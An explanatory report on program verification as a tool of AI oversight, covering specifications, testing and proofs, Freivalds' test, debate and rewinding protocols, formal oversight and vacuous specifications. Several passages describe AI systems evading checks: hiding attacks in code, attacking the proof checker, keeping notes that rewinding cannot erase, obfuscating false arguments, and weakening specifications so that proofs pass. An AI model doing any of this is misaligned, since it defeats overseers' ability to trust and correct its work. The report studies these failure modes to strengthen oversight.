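# Program verification in AI oversight: checking code and auditing other AI outputs

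## Programs, specifications and the kinds of check

Program verification means establishing that a computer program does what it is supposed to do. Engineers have long verified human-written software by running it, reading it and, for a small share of critical systems, proving theorems about it. AI systems now write most of the new code at some large companies, and people use the same methods to oversee those systems. The AI system, called the producer, produces code or some other output, and a checker accepts or rejects it. The checker may be a set of tests, proof-checking software, another AI model or a person.

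### A program and its specification

A program is a finite text of instructions that a computer follows to turn an input into an output. Take a program that receives a list of whole numbers and should return the largest. A correct version in the programming language Python has six lines:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
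    return best
```

It starts with the first number as the best so far, goes through the list from left to right, and replaces the best whenever it meets a larger number. For the list [3, 8, 5] the best is 3, then 8, and stays at 8. A wrong version is shorter:

```
def largest(numbers):
    return 0
```

This program ignores the list, but it still gives the right answer for any list whose largest number is 0, such as [0] or [-4, 0, -2].

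Judging the second program wrong requires a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do. For the example, the specification could require that, given any list L with at least one number in it, the program finishes and returns a number r such that r is in L and no number in L is greater than r. The requirement that L have at least one number is the precondition, which fixes the inputs that the specification covers. It excludes the empty list, which has no largest number and would crash the correct program. The two requirements on r form the postcondition, which must be true when the program finishes. The list [3] shows that the program that always returns 0 violates the specification, because 0 is not in the list. Dropping either requirement on r would allow some wrong program to meet the specification.

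A program can meet its specification and still not be useful. Suppose a weather station records 999 whenever its thermometer fails, and someone tries to find the day's highest temperature with a program that correctly returns the largest number it is given. The program returns 999, as specified, but the specification was wrong for the job. Engineers therefore separate verification, checking whether the program meets the specification, from validation, checking whether the specification captures what people wanted. The software engineer Barry Boehm put the difference as two questions: "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?" No check of the program against its specification would have exposed the 999, so someone has to compare the specification with the purpose, which takes some judgment.

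Engineers often use "verification" to mean testing as well as proof. The narrower term "formal verification" means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers.

### Five kinds of check

Testing runs the program. Static analysis uses software to examine the program's text without running it. A proof also works from the text, but it requires a specification of the particular program, which most static analysis does not need. AI and human reviewers read the code and may also run it.

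| Check | What it needs | What a pass means | Which way it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A program that runs, a choice of inputs, and a rule for judging each result (a test oracle) | The results were right on the inputs tried | Mostly accepts bad work, since faults can lie on inputs nobody tried; a mistaken oracle rejects good work |
| Static analysis | The program's text and a list of fault types to look for | The tool found no fault of those types | Depends on the design: cautious tools reject good work, lenient ones accept bad work |
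| Proof | A formal specification, a proof, and software that checks the proof | The program meets the specification on every input covered, provided the proof checker and the other trusted parts are right | Rejects good work that comes without a proof; accepts bad work if the specification is wrong |
| AI review | The code, preferably with the surrounding codebase and the means to run it, and some account of what the author intended | The model reported no fault | Both ways; developers can trade one error against the other |
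| Human review | A reader with enough time and enough knowledge of the code | The reader raised no objection | Both ways; haste favours accepting bad work |

The two small programs show how much the meaning of a pass depends on the check. A single test on [3, 8, 5] catches the program that always returns 0, but a test suite made up of [0] and [-4, 0, -2] passes it. A static analyser that looks for possible crashes also passes this program, which cannot crash, and flags the correct one, which would crash on an empty list. The analyser is working properly, but it checks only for crashes, so it is a mistake to read its results as showing which program returns the largest number.

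Designers of static analysers choose whether to tolerate missed errors or false alarms. Astrée, which analyses C and C++ programs, lists every possible error of certain kinds, such as division by zero. As a result, some of the errors it lists may never occur. The designers of extended static checkers, another family of tools, let them miss some real errors so that programmers would face fewer false alarms.

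After each step of the correct program, the best so far is the largest number read so far. At the end of the list it is therefore the largest of all, which proves the program correct. No such proof exists for the program that always returns 0, because the list [3] is a counterexample.

Any competent reviewer, human or AI, would object to "return 0" immediately, but that is weak evidence about how the same reviewer would do with a change of several thousand lines. AI review can also be adjusted to miss fewer faults or to raise fewer false alarms. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a code reviewer that OpenAI built for its own engineers and its customers. They let it miss somewhat more real faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers will bypass a noisy tool. For the automatic checks they use while training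 code-writing models, they prefer to tolerate more false alarms and miss fewer faults.

### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

Every one of these checks errs somewhere, and nobody can build software that returns the right verdict for every program and every specification. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in a 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem says that for any non-trivial property of what programs do when they run, no procedure gives a correct yes-or-no answer for all programs. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem covers only behaviour, not properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "if", which anyone can check with a text editor.

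The argument is short enough to give for the running example. Suppose somebody had a procedure D that always finishes and correctly tells whether a program returns the largest number of every non-empty list. Pick any program a and any input i, and build a new program t:

```
def t(numbers):
    a(i)
    return largest(numbers)
```

Program t first runs a on i, discards the result, and then finds the largest number in its own input list. If a stops on i, t returns the largest number for every non-empty list and so meets the specification. If a runs forever, t never returns anything and fails it. From D's verdict on t, we could therefore work out whether a stops on i. Deciding this for every program and every input is the halting problem, which no procedure can solve. If a procedure could predict halting, we could use it to build a program that looks up the prediction about itself and then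 does the opposite. Hence D cannot exist. Similar constructions rule out a procedure for deciding any other non-trivial property of behaviour.

It follows that an automatic checker of behaviour will wrongly accept some programs, wrongly reject some or fail to answer on some. This holds for every algorithm, however capable, including AI models that read code.

The theorem concerns a single procedure that must work for all programs, so it does not make any particular program unverifiable. In the example above, a few lines of reasoning showed that the correct version is correct, and one list showed that the other version is not. The theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory. If a program has finitely many possible states, a technique called model checking can in principle examine them all, although in practice there are often far too many.

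For oversight, the most useful way around the theorem is to require the producer to supply a proof of correctness with the program. The checker then has to check only that proof, rather than work out whether an arbitrary program is correct. A proof in a formal language is a finite text in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so software can check it step by step and always finish. The checker rejects any program without a valid proof, even if the program is correct.

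Program t shows how this shifts the burden to the producer. A producer that does not know whether a stops on i cannot prove that t is correct, and the checker can reject t without settling the question. The checker will therefore reject some correct programs, some of them permanently, because for any fixed and sound set of proof rules there are correct programs that have no proof under those rules. This is often acceptable, since the producer can usually write a simpler program for the same job. Here it can delete the unnecessary line that runs a and prove that the rest is correct. Many programming languages already make a mild form of this trade-off. Their type systems reject any program whose text breaks certain rules, including some programs that would have run without error, but the programs they accept are free of a whole class of mistakes.

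### Scalable oversight and the volume of AI-written code

Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for them to judge unaided. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes the aim for code as keeping the human ability to verify it growing as quickly as the ability of AI to produce it. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade its AI reviewer's comments had trouble telling whether a comment was right when the code was not their own. Trębacz recalls dismissing comments on familiar code and finding, after an hour of investigation, that the reviewer had been correct. Trębacz treats checking outputs as only one layer of oversight, alongside monitoring a model's reasoning and its actions before they take effect.

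The volume of code makes the matter pressing now. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. But the number of lines is close to the right measure of how much work reviewers face. Google puts the AI-generated share of its new code at 75%, up from 25% in 2024, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Use is also spreading to non-programmers, many of whom presumably cannot review code at all. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that active users of Codex, OpenAI's tool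 for delegating coding and other work to AI agents, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development.

Much of the extra code waits for review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms before and after they adopted AI coding tools, making use of differences in when they adopted them. Coding agents raised the lines of code written by 30%. The number of finished tasks did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review, which took longer, with reviewers sending more changes back for revision. They updated the paper with newer data in November 2026, and Woodruff (2026) summarises the update in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Lines of code were now up 44%, and the time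 from submitting a change to its approval was up 56%. People already familiar with the code did 83% of reviews. A firm therefore cannot expand its review capacity quickly by hiring, because newcomers take time to learn the code.

It is less clear whether reviewers under this load still read carefully. In the updated data, firms moved labour from writing code to reviewing it, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which suggests that review was holding up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reported more worrying results from one software company, where it followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The AI-authored share of changes rose from near zero to about 90%, the load on each reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company may not be typical, because its technology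 chief had set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer, which gave reviewers a reason to approve changes with little scrutiny. The rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat. Neither these rates nor the bug reports in the updated data are fully reassuring, because they include only the faults that somebody has noticed.

Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey that a vendor of AI review tools sponsored. Of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders surveyed, 45% said review capacity was their biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

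In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) concludes from such pressures that mandatory human review of code from AI agents neither provides meaningful assurance nor scales, and that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply. The studies of volume support the point about scale, but they do not show that an agent's approval deserves more trust than a tired engineer's. Showing that would require evidence about the agents' error rates. Many organisations have not waited for this evidence. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those same agents wrote, while 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

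## Why oversight of stronger AI depends on checking its work

A supervisor who can do a task can check someone else's result by redoing the task and comparing the results. This fails when the producer is more capable than the supervisor or produces more work than anyone could redo. The supervisor then has to trust the producer or judge the result directly, and judging helps only if it takes less skill or labour than doing the task. Most proposals for scalable oversight depend on that condition, though they differ in where they apply the check.

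### Whether judging is easier than doing

In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, OpenAI hoped to hand most alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, to AI systems. People would review the research instead of producing it. The plan depended on its claim that reviewing is "substantially easier", especially with AI help. OpenAI had some evidence that such help works. People found on average 50% more flaws in a model's summaries when the model also wrote criticisms of them. The plan warned, however, that an AI assistant could pass its own biases and weaknesses on to the human verdict, and that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use.

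*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, by Leike, defends the premise that checking work is easier than doing it. Many puzzles, such as drawing up a timetable without clashes, have solutions that are quick to check but, most computer scientists believe, slow to find. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Leike's most relevant example is academic review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours by Leike's estimate, while four reviews of it take about 12 hours in total. Two committees that judged the same papers separately still agreed on 77% of decisions. This is weaker support than it looks, because NeurIPS rejects roughly three papers in four, so two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree more than 60% of the time. Agreement also does not show that either committee was right.

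Leike also gave exceptions. For example, telling a real signature from a forgery is harder than signing your own name. Checking also saves almost no work with the report's small program, which finds the largest number in a list. Finding that number takes one pass through the list, and so does confirming that a given number is the largest. The Qwen team, which builds Alibaba's AI models, has even argued that checking has become the harder part.

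The most important exception for oversight is work from a hostile producer. If an AI system might have hidden an attack in its code, the supervisor cannot safely run the code to test it. Leike thought that rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding the flaw. Whether judging is easier than doing therefore depends on the task, the tools and whether the producer is trying to deceive.

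### Freivalds' test

For some tasks the saving is large and easy to calculate. A matrix is a table of numbers, and each entry in the product of two matrices A and B combines a row of A with a column of B. If both have n rows and n columns, the product has n² entries and each takes n multiplications, so the schoolbook method needs n³. Suppose an AI system returns a matrix C and claims that it equals AB. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check such a claim without multiplying the matrices:

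1. Choose a column r with n entries, each 0 or 1 by the toss of a coin.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r, and reject C if Cr differs from A(Br).

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes only n² multiplications, and the test does this three times. Here is a small case in which C has one wrong entry, 51 where the product has 50:

```
A = | 1 2 |   B = | 5 6 |   AB = | 19 22 |   C = | 19 22 |
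    | 3 4 |       | 7 8 |        | 43 50 |       | 43 51 |
```

With r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), so the supervisor rejects C. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the supervisor misses the error. Of the four possible columns, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

A random column r of 0s and 1s exposes any wrong C with probability at least 1/2. If C is wrong, D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. With the other entries of r fixed, switching the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the i-th entry of Dr by that nonzero amount, so at most one of the two equally likely settings makes it zero. Twenty independent columns all miss the error with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

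For matrices of size 10,000, recomputing the product takes about 10¹² multiplications. Twenty checks take 20 × 3 × 10⁸, or 6 × 10⁹, roughly 170 times fewer. The supervisor doesn't need to know how the producer found C or whether the producer is honest. The coin tosses must stay secret until the producer has handed over C, because a producer that could predict the supervisor would use (1, 0) could put anything in the second column undetected.

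### Interactive proofs and the trouble with human judgement

Freivalds' test is a very short example of an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier may ask questions and make random choices. A good protocol lets an honest prover convince the verifier of any true claim, but gives a dishonest prover only a small chance of getting a false claim accepted.

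Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that such protocols let a verifier with a modest amount of time check any computation that fits in a modest amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponential time. "Modest" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Later protocols also kept the prover's work within realistic limits.

These protocols need a complete mathematical description of the task because they turn the computation into algebra and test it at random points. Much of what people want from AI has no such description. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses the example of drafting a legal contract. Whether a clause is right depends on human judgement, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Theorists treat human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose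 workings nobody can inspect. The main theorems about interactive proofs become false once a computation can consult an arbitrary oracle.

### Debate

A second AI system can make up for the missing description. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Suppose a lawyer can rate the risk of any clause in a contract with 10,000 clauses, and an AI system claims that the highest rating would be 7. To verify this alone, the lawyer would have to rate every clause. Now suppose a second system is rewarded for refuting the first. The first system points to a clause that it says would get a 7, and the second points to any clause that it says would get more. The lawyer then rates only the clauses they point to, however long the contract is.

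The 2018 proposal put no limit on the computing power of the debaters, so honesty might have won only by a search that no real model could carry out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed that gap with what they call doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater and the judge both work within tight limits. Take a task of T steps, some of them ordinary computation and some of them human judgements. The simplest of their protocols has three moves:

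1. The first debater writes out all T steps and the final answer. Where a step needs a human judgement, it predicts what a person would say.
2. The second debater names one step that it considers wrong, along with the earlier steps on which that one depends.
3. The judge examines only the named step, by repeating the computation or asking a person. The first debater wins if the step is right.

If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must fail to follow from those before it, and an honest opponent can find that step by working through the task. If every step is right, a dishonest opponent has no error to identify. For a task of length T, the honest debater's work grows as T log T, only slightly faster than the task, and the number of human judgements does not depend on the task's length.

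People disagree, so a second protocol treats a judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person, and the first debater now predicts probabilities. In one example, the first debater reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because it expects three-quarters of people to see a clear flaw in the study's method. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

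Here the theorem also requires that small errors in the predicted probabilities not change the final answer much. The average of many people's answers meets this condition, but whether an odd or even number of people said yes does not, because changing a single answer flips the result. A constant K measures how sensitive the final answer is to these errors. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² and does not depend on T, but it can still be enormous. For K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, so the theorem shows how the amount of work grows but cannot be used to estimate how much a real debate would need.

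*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) contains a related result for all problems that debate can settle when the debaters have unlimited computing power. The number of places the judge has to look at in the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so making a problem a thousand times larger adds a fixed number of places.

The guarantees of doubly-efficient debate also depend on three conditions. The debaters must be able to predict human judgements accurately. A complete written argument must exist that people could check step by step, given enough time. And training must produce a debater that uses the honest strategy. The theorem shows that this strategy exists and wins, but not that training will find it. This matters because Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend people to judge debates only during training. Afterwards, the user accepts the first system's answer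 unless the second system objects.

Another difficulty is that the proofs treat human judgements as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption and states its guarantees in terms of how often a person makes a mistake in a check. It also reviews experiments in which experimenters assigned a single adviser the wrong answer half the time. Human and AI judges were less accurate with that adviser than with a debate between opponents. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

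### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Requiring a debater to write out every step is a heavy demand when the software is large. In a recursive debate, the two systems instead narrow the debate to the part they dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for code review. One system submits a large change, and the other says that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function on that input. The second disputes a single library call, the first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can settle this by checking the version, without reading the rest of the change.

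A dishonest debater can defeat this method by splitting a false claim into parts so that nobody can tell which part is false. Take a number x that is the product of two very large primes. Fast tests show that x is not prime, but no known fast method finds its factors on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater says that x is prime, divides the range from 2 to the square root of x into ten intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest opponent knows that one of these ten claims is false, but it has to pick one to attack and can only guess.

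The 2025 protocol changes the opponent's job from finding the flaw to estimating where flaws might be. The prover makes a claim and splits it into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim, predicts whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it in turn. In each round, the prover earns a reward if the estimator's new probabilities conflict with its previous one in the predicted direction. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

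In the example, the estimator answers that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be false. It therefore gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with its certainty that x is not prime. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by 10 percentage points. If the prover uses the same strategy again, the error falls to about 1 point. The prover could gain more only by knowing where the factor lies.

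Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can limit a dishonest prover's winnings in this way, on average over many questions. An honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do is stable, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to fail before it became false. The claim that no clause in a contract would be rated above 7 is much less stable, since one exception refutes it. Mathematical proofs are unstable for the same reason. If a prover has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require mathematical subclaims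 to be proved in Lean, a language whose proofs software can check, and keep debate for the rest.

The new protocol reduces the number of runs most for arguments with many subclaims that each matter little, but the bound on the estimator's work is also worst for those arguments. With ten subclaims per round and four rounds, an ordinary recursive debate might have to run about 10⁴ times before the judge caught one flaw. If the argument is as stable as the one about the drug, the new protocol needs about 4⁴, or 256, runs, ignoring constants. But the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2³ⁿ for n subclaims, which is about a billion when n is ten.

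The guarantee is also about training, where the rewards favour correct answers on average. Well-trained systems should therefore mostly answer correctly, but the outcome of a single debate does not prove its answer right. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Three researchers who then joined as authors found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version.

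### Checking a single system by rewinding it

Every form of debate needs one of the two systems to argue for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (*How to Avoid Debate*, 2026) point out that this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true. They wanted a protocol with a single, untrusted prover. Other researchers had already proved that no such protocol works for every task that relies on an oracle, and the contract example shows why. If one clause out of 10,000 would get a 9, a lawyer who rates 100 clauses at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

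Chen and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to robust tasks, whose outcome stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. One way to make a task robust is to ask several people each question and take the majority answer. They argue that an outcome that depends on a few fallible human answers means little. That argument is reasonable for an opinion survey but less so for security, where a single flaw in a large program can be enough for an attacker.

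Their protocols require more work from the verifier than debate does. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) reduces that work by using an ability that supervisors have over AI systems but not over people. A supervisor who runs the prover on its own machine can save the prover's state and return to it later. The prover first carries out the whole task and commits to a long record of it, including every human answer it relied on. The verifier then reads only a few parts of this record by questioning the prover. A dishonest prover could adapt each reply to earlier questions, so the verifier rewinds it to the same saved state before every question.

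The prover writes the record in a special code that lets the verifier detect inconsistencies from those few places. The verifier then picks some of the recorded human answers at random and compares them with real ones. Suppose the outcome can be wrong only if more than 30% of the answers are false. If the prover has reported a wrong outcome, the chance that 80 random answers are all true is less than one in two trillion.

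Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with an image classifier in place of the human judge. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels and is right 59% of the time. The task was to show it many random sets of six pixels from one image and report whether a majority of its guesses favoured a given digit. With about 67 million sets (2²⁶), the verifier consulted the classifier about 80 times, and the check took an eighth as long as doing the task directly. Below about seven million sets, doing the task directly was faster than checking. At the largest sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as doing the task directly.

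This shows that the protocol runs and that the work it requires grows as predicted, but the task was easy. As Guan and colleagues say, the verifier could have estimated the majority from a similar number of random sets without a prover. They also chose 50 images for which the majority was clear. They have not tried the protocol on a task in which later questions depend on earlier answers, which is where it would be useful. The protocol also fails if the prover can store notes that rewinding does not erase, so an AI agent with open internet access could defeat it.

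An advantage of the protocol is that it needs no cryptography. The proof systems now in wide use, mainly in blockchains, assume that certain problems are hard to solve. Guan and colleagues question whether oversight should rest on such assumptions while AI is increasing the scrutiny of them.

### Scalable formal oversight

Unlike debate, another group of proposals requires an exact specification. In *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, von Hippel (2026) uses "scalable formal oversight" for any method that relies on formal verification and related techniques to audit the work of AI systems that may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined the term, and von Hippel counts the 2024 Guaranteed Safe AI framework among its forerunners. The simplest version requires a checkable proof with every program.

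Program verification is attractive because it checks the work rather than the model that produced it. A valid proof that a program returns the largest number in a list holds whether the model that wrote it was honest, deceptive or lucky. Debate, by contrast, works only if training went well, and reading a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning is sincere. The old objection that proofs take too much work is also weaker now that AI systems can write many of them.

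Von Hippel acknowledges several gaps in this approach. Code can satisfy its specification and still do harm in a way nobody thought to rule out. A sufficiently capable system might attack the proof checker, in which case the audit would no longer be independent of the model. Many tasks do not produce code. The biggest obstacle, in von Hippel's view, is that writing specifications is very hard even for experts, and "so far nobody has even remotely solved this".

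A commenter on the post argued that better tools can help with verification but can't settle validation, because no check within the formal system can establish how well the specification fits the world. Von Hippel agreed. Another commenter worried that the research would mainly make AI agents, including misaligned ones, better programmers. Von Hippel shared the concern, but expected AI to surpass people at software engineering within about two years regardless, and thought it better to have some means of formal control by then.

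### The client who cannot judge

The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the premise behind all these schemes in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* The essay opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client does not know enough to see that the request makes no sense. Wentworth thinks the same thing usually happens when people hire someone for mental work they could not do themselves. The expert may hide faults in the result, or both sides may wrongly believe they have understood each other. An honest expert may quietly guess what the client needs and guess wrong. People who asked an AI system to solve alignment would be in the client's position, and would probably know very little about the subject.

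Commenters objected that this would rule out most of the modern economy, since companies make iPhones and airliners that no one person could design. Wentworth replied that such cases work because the products are largely standardised, because experts monitor other experts, or because the person in charge could have done any single part of the job. As a counterexample, Wentworth described an uncle who runs a septic business and hired someone to write a simple customer-tracking app, which turned out to be a mess. One commenter answered that people can notice an app is slow and buggy without knowing how to program. Wentworth agreed but said the uncle could not tell good developers from bad ones beforehand, and could not afford to keep paying for whole apps until one was good.

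According to the most useful reply, a client who outsources work needs a clear test of success more than the expert's skills. President Kennedy could not have designed a moon rocket, but anyone could see whether the astronauts landed and came home. People who could never have made a vaccine can see from a clinical trial that it works. But Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine at any price, partly because nobody in the eighteenth century had a standard way to test one. Wentworth and the commenter roughly agreed that alignment currently lacks such a test. Wentworth advised people to study the problem themselves, because doing so makes them better at judging other people's solutions.

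Other commenters, like Leike, noted that the objection applies equally to human researchers. If people cannot recognise a good solution, they will not recognise one that a colleague finds either. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers human research because they think AI research is impossible to judge. It is less reassuring about deception, since a human colleague is less likely than a misaligned AI system to look for errors that reviewers will miss.

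One commenter brought up interactive proofs as evidence that a weak judge can check a strong expert. Wentworth answered that complexity theory always starts from a formally specified problem, so it leaves out the client's main difficulty, knowing what to ask for. This seems right, and it limits what the protocols above can do. Freivalds' test can check that C is the product of A and B, but not that the supervisor needed that product. Debate depends less on a formal specification, because human judgement can settle individual steps, but somebody still has to pose the question and tell good steps from bad ones. The objection is therefore weak when people can say exactly what a program should do, but strong when they are unsure what they want, and they are unsure what would make an AI system safe.

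### How much depends on checking programs

Oversight does not require anyone to check programs. Debate can apply to a contract or a literature review. People can judge some research by its results, as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* recommends. The speaker is most hopeful about automating the parts of alignment research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, and would then use the results to help automate the more conceptual parts. A companion essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, offers some reassurance, because trouble with evaluation would also slow the automation of other fields, including research that makes AI more capable. But mistakes in those fields may matter less, and the solutions may come too late for alignment.

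Developers can also reduce the number of problems that checks on finished work need to catch. They can watch a model's reasoning and block dangerous actions before they take effect, as Trębacz recommends alongside code review. They can also limit the model's access and permissions. Leike's automated researcher, for example, would need no internet connection, lasting memory or permission to run arbitrary code. A supervisor who distrusts a program can have a weaker but more trusted system rewrite it, though the result loses some of the stronger system's skill. If developers could make a model reliably honest, or read its intentions from its internal workings, they could accept much of its output on trust. But they would need evidence that they had succeeded, and the usual way of training models to behave well already relies on people or other models judging their outputs.

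Most of these routes rely on software, including the sandbox that confines an agent, the monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, the code that scores an experiment and the verifier in a rewinding protocol. A fault in any of these programs can let bad work through even when the human judgement is sound. If AI systems also write this code, as they now write most of the code at Anthropic, the supervisor has to check it before relying on it.

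## Writing down what a program must do

A supervisor needs a specification before checking any of this software. Proof software compares a program with the specification it is given, so a wrong program can pass with a valid proof if the specification is too weak. Writing a good specification means listing the properties that matter, deciding how much of the program's behaviour to describe, putting the description into a formal language, and then testing the specification.

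### Choosing and writing the properties

A program that returns the largest number in a list has few properties to specify, but software that does several things at once has many more. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a concurrent queue, which lets several parts of a program add and remove items at the same time. Someone has to decide whether the queue only needs to avoid corrupting memory or must also return items in the order they were added. Someone also has to decide what to assume, such as whether the computer can run out of memory and which operations cannot be interrupted. Proof software cannot make these choices, and Tolmach and Klaus note that a valid proof of the wrong property still gives the wrong result.

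The next choice is between a full description of behaviour and a few safety properties. A full description fixes which outputs are right for every input. A safety property rules out one kind of harm, such as reading memory outside the list. Safety properties are shorter and easier to review, but they leave most behaviour unspecified. The program that always returns 0 satisfies this one because it never reads outside the list. Full descriptions rule out far more errors but take far more work. The operating-system kernel seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of C, has a proof that its code does exactly what its specification requires, but this took years of expert work on the specification. A reasonable compromise is to fully describe the small components that everything else relies on and use only safety properties elsewhere.

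A full specification should describe the result and leave the method open. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, give the example of a program that sorts the items at every third position of a list and leaves the others alone. Their specification has three conditions: the output contains the same items as the input, the items at the other positions have not moved, and the items at every third position are in ascending order. Without the first condition, a program could write zeros into every third position and pass. Some published specifications repeat the algorithm, as Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) note in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. A mistake in the algorithm can then appear in the specification too, and proving that the program meets the specification will not expose it.

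Here is the specification for the largest-number program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Largest(L: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |L| > 0
  ensures r in L
  ensures forall n :: n in L ==> n <= r
```

The line with `requires` is the precondition, and the two lines with `ensures` form the postcondition. The last line means that every n in L is at most r. By default, Dafny accepts a program only if it can prove that the program finishes, so the specification needs no line for that. These conditions allow exactly one right answer for each list. If r and s both met them, r would be at most s because r is in L, and s would be at most r because s is in L, so they would be equal.

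### Specifications that are too weak or too strong

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a weak specification for the same task. Its postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. A verifier using this specification would accept a program that always returns 0, even though the largest number in [5, 3, 7] is 7. It would also reject a correct program, because the largest number in [-4, -2] is -2, which is below 0.

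Preconditions and postconditions can each be too loose or too tight, which gives four kinds of mistake. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division to test specifications.

| Mistake | Example for the largest number | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition excludes valid inputs | All numbers in L must differ | The proof does not cover lists such as [5, 5] |
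| The precondition admits invalid inputs | L may be empty | No program can satisfy the specification, since nothing is in an empty list |
| The postcondition allows wrong outputs | No number in L exceeds r, but r need not be in L | 1,000 is an acceptable answer for [5, 3, 7] |
| The postcondition forbids right outputs | r must exceed the number at every other position | [7, 7] has no acceptable answer |

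A specification that admits invalid inputs or forbids correct outputs tends to block the proof, so somebody usually notices the error. One that excludes valid inputs or allows wrong outputs makes the proof easier, and a wrong program can pass verification. A specification that a wrong program can satisfy is vacuous. In the extreme case it is trivial, because every output meets the postcondition or no input meets the precondition.

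Vacuous specifications are particularly dangerous when an AI system produces the program. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, found that models in training exploited weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. A system that also controls the specification can weaken it until the proof succeeds. Bursuc and colleagues therefore prevented models from editing the specification, which ruled out changes such as replacing the postcondition with "true".

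### How often verified programs have weak specifications

Bursuc and colleagues use the term "vericoding" to mean having an AI model write a program and its proof from a formal specification. Their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications written in Dafny, Lean or Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. At least one of the 2025 models they tested solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the main set of Lean tasks.

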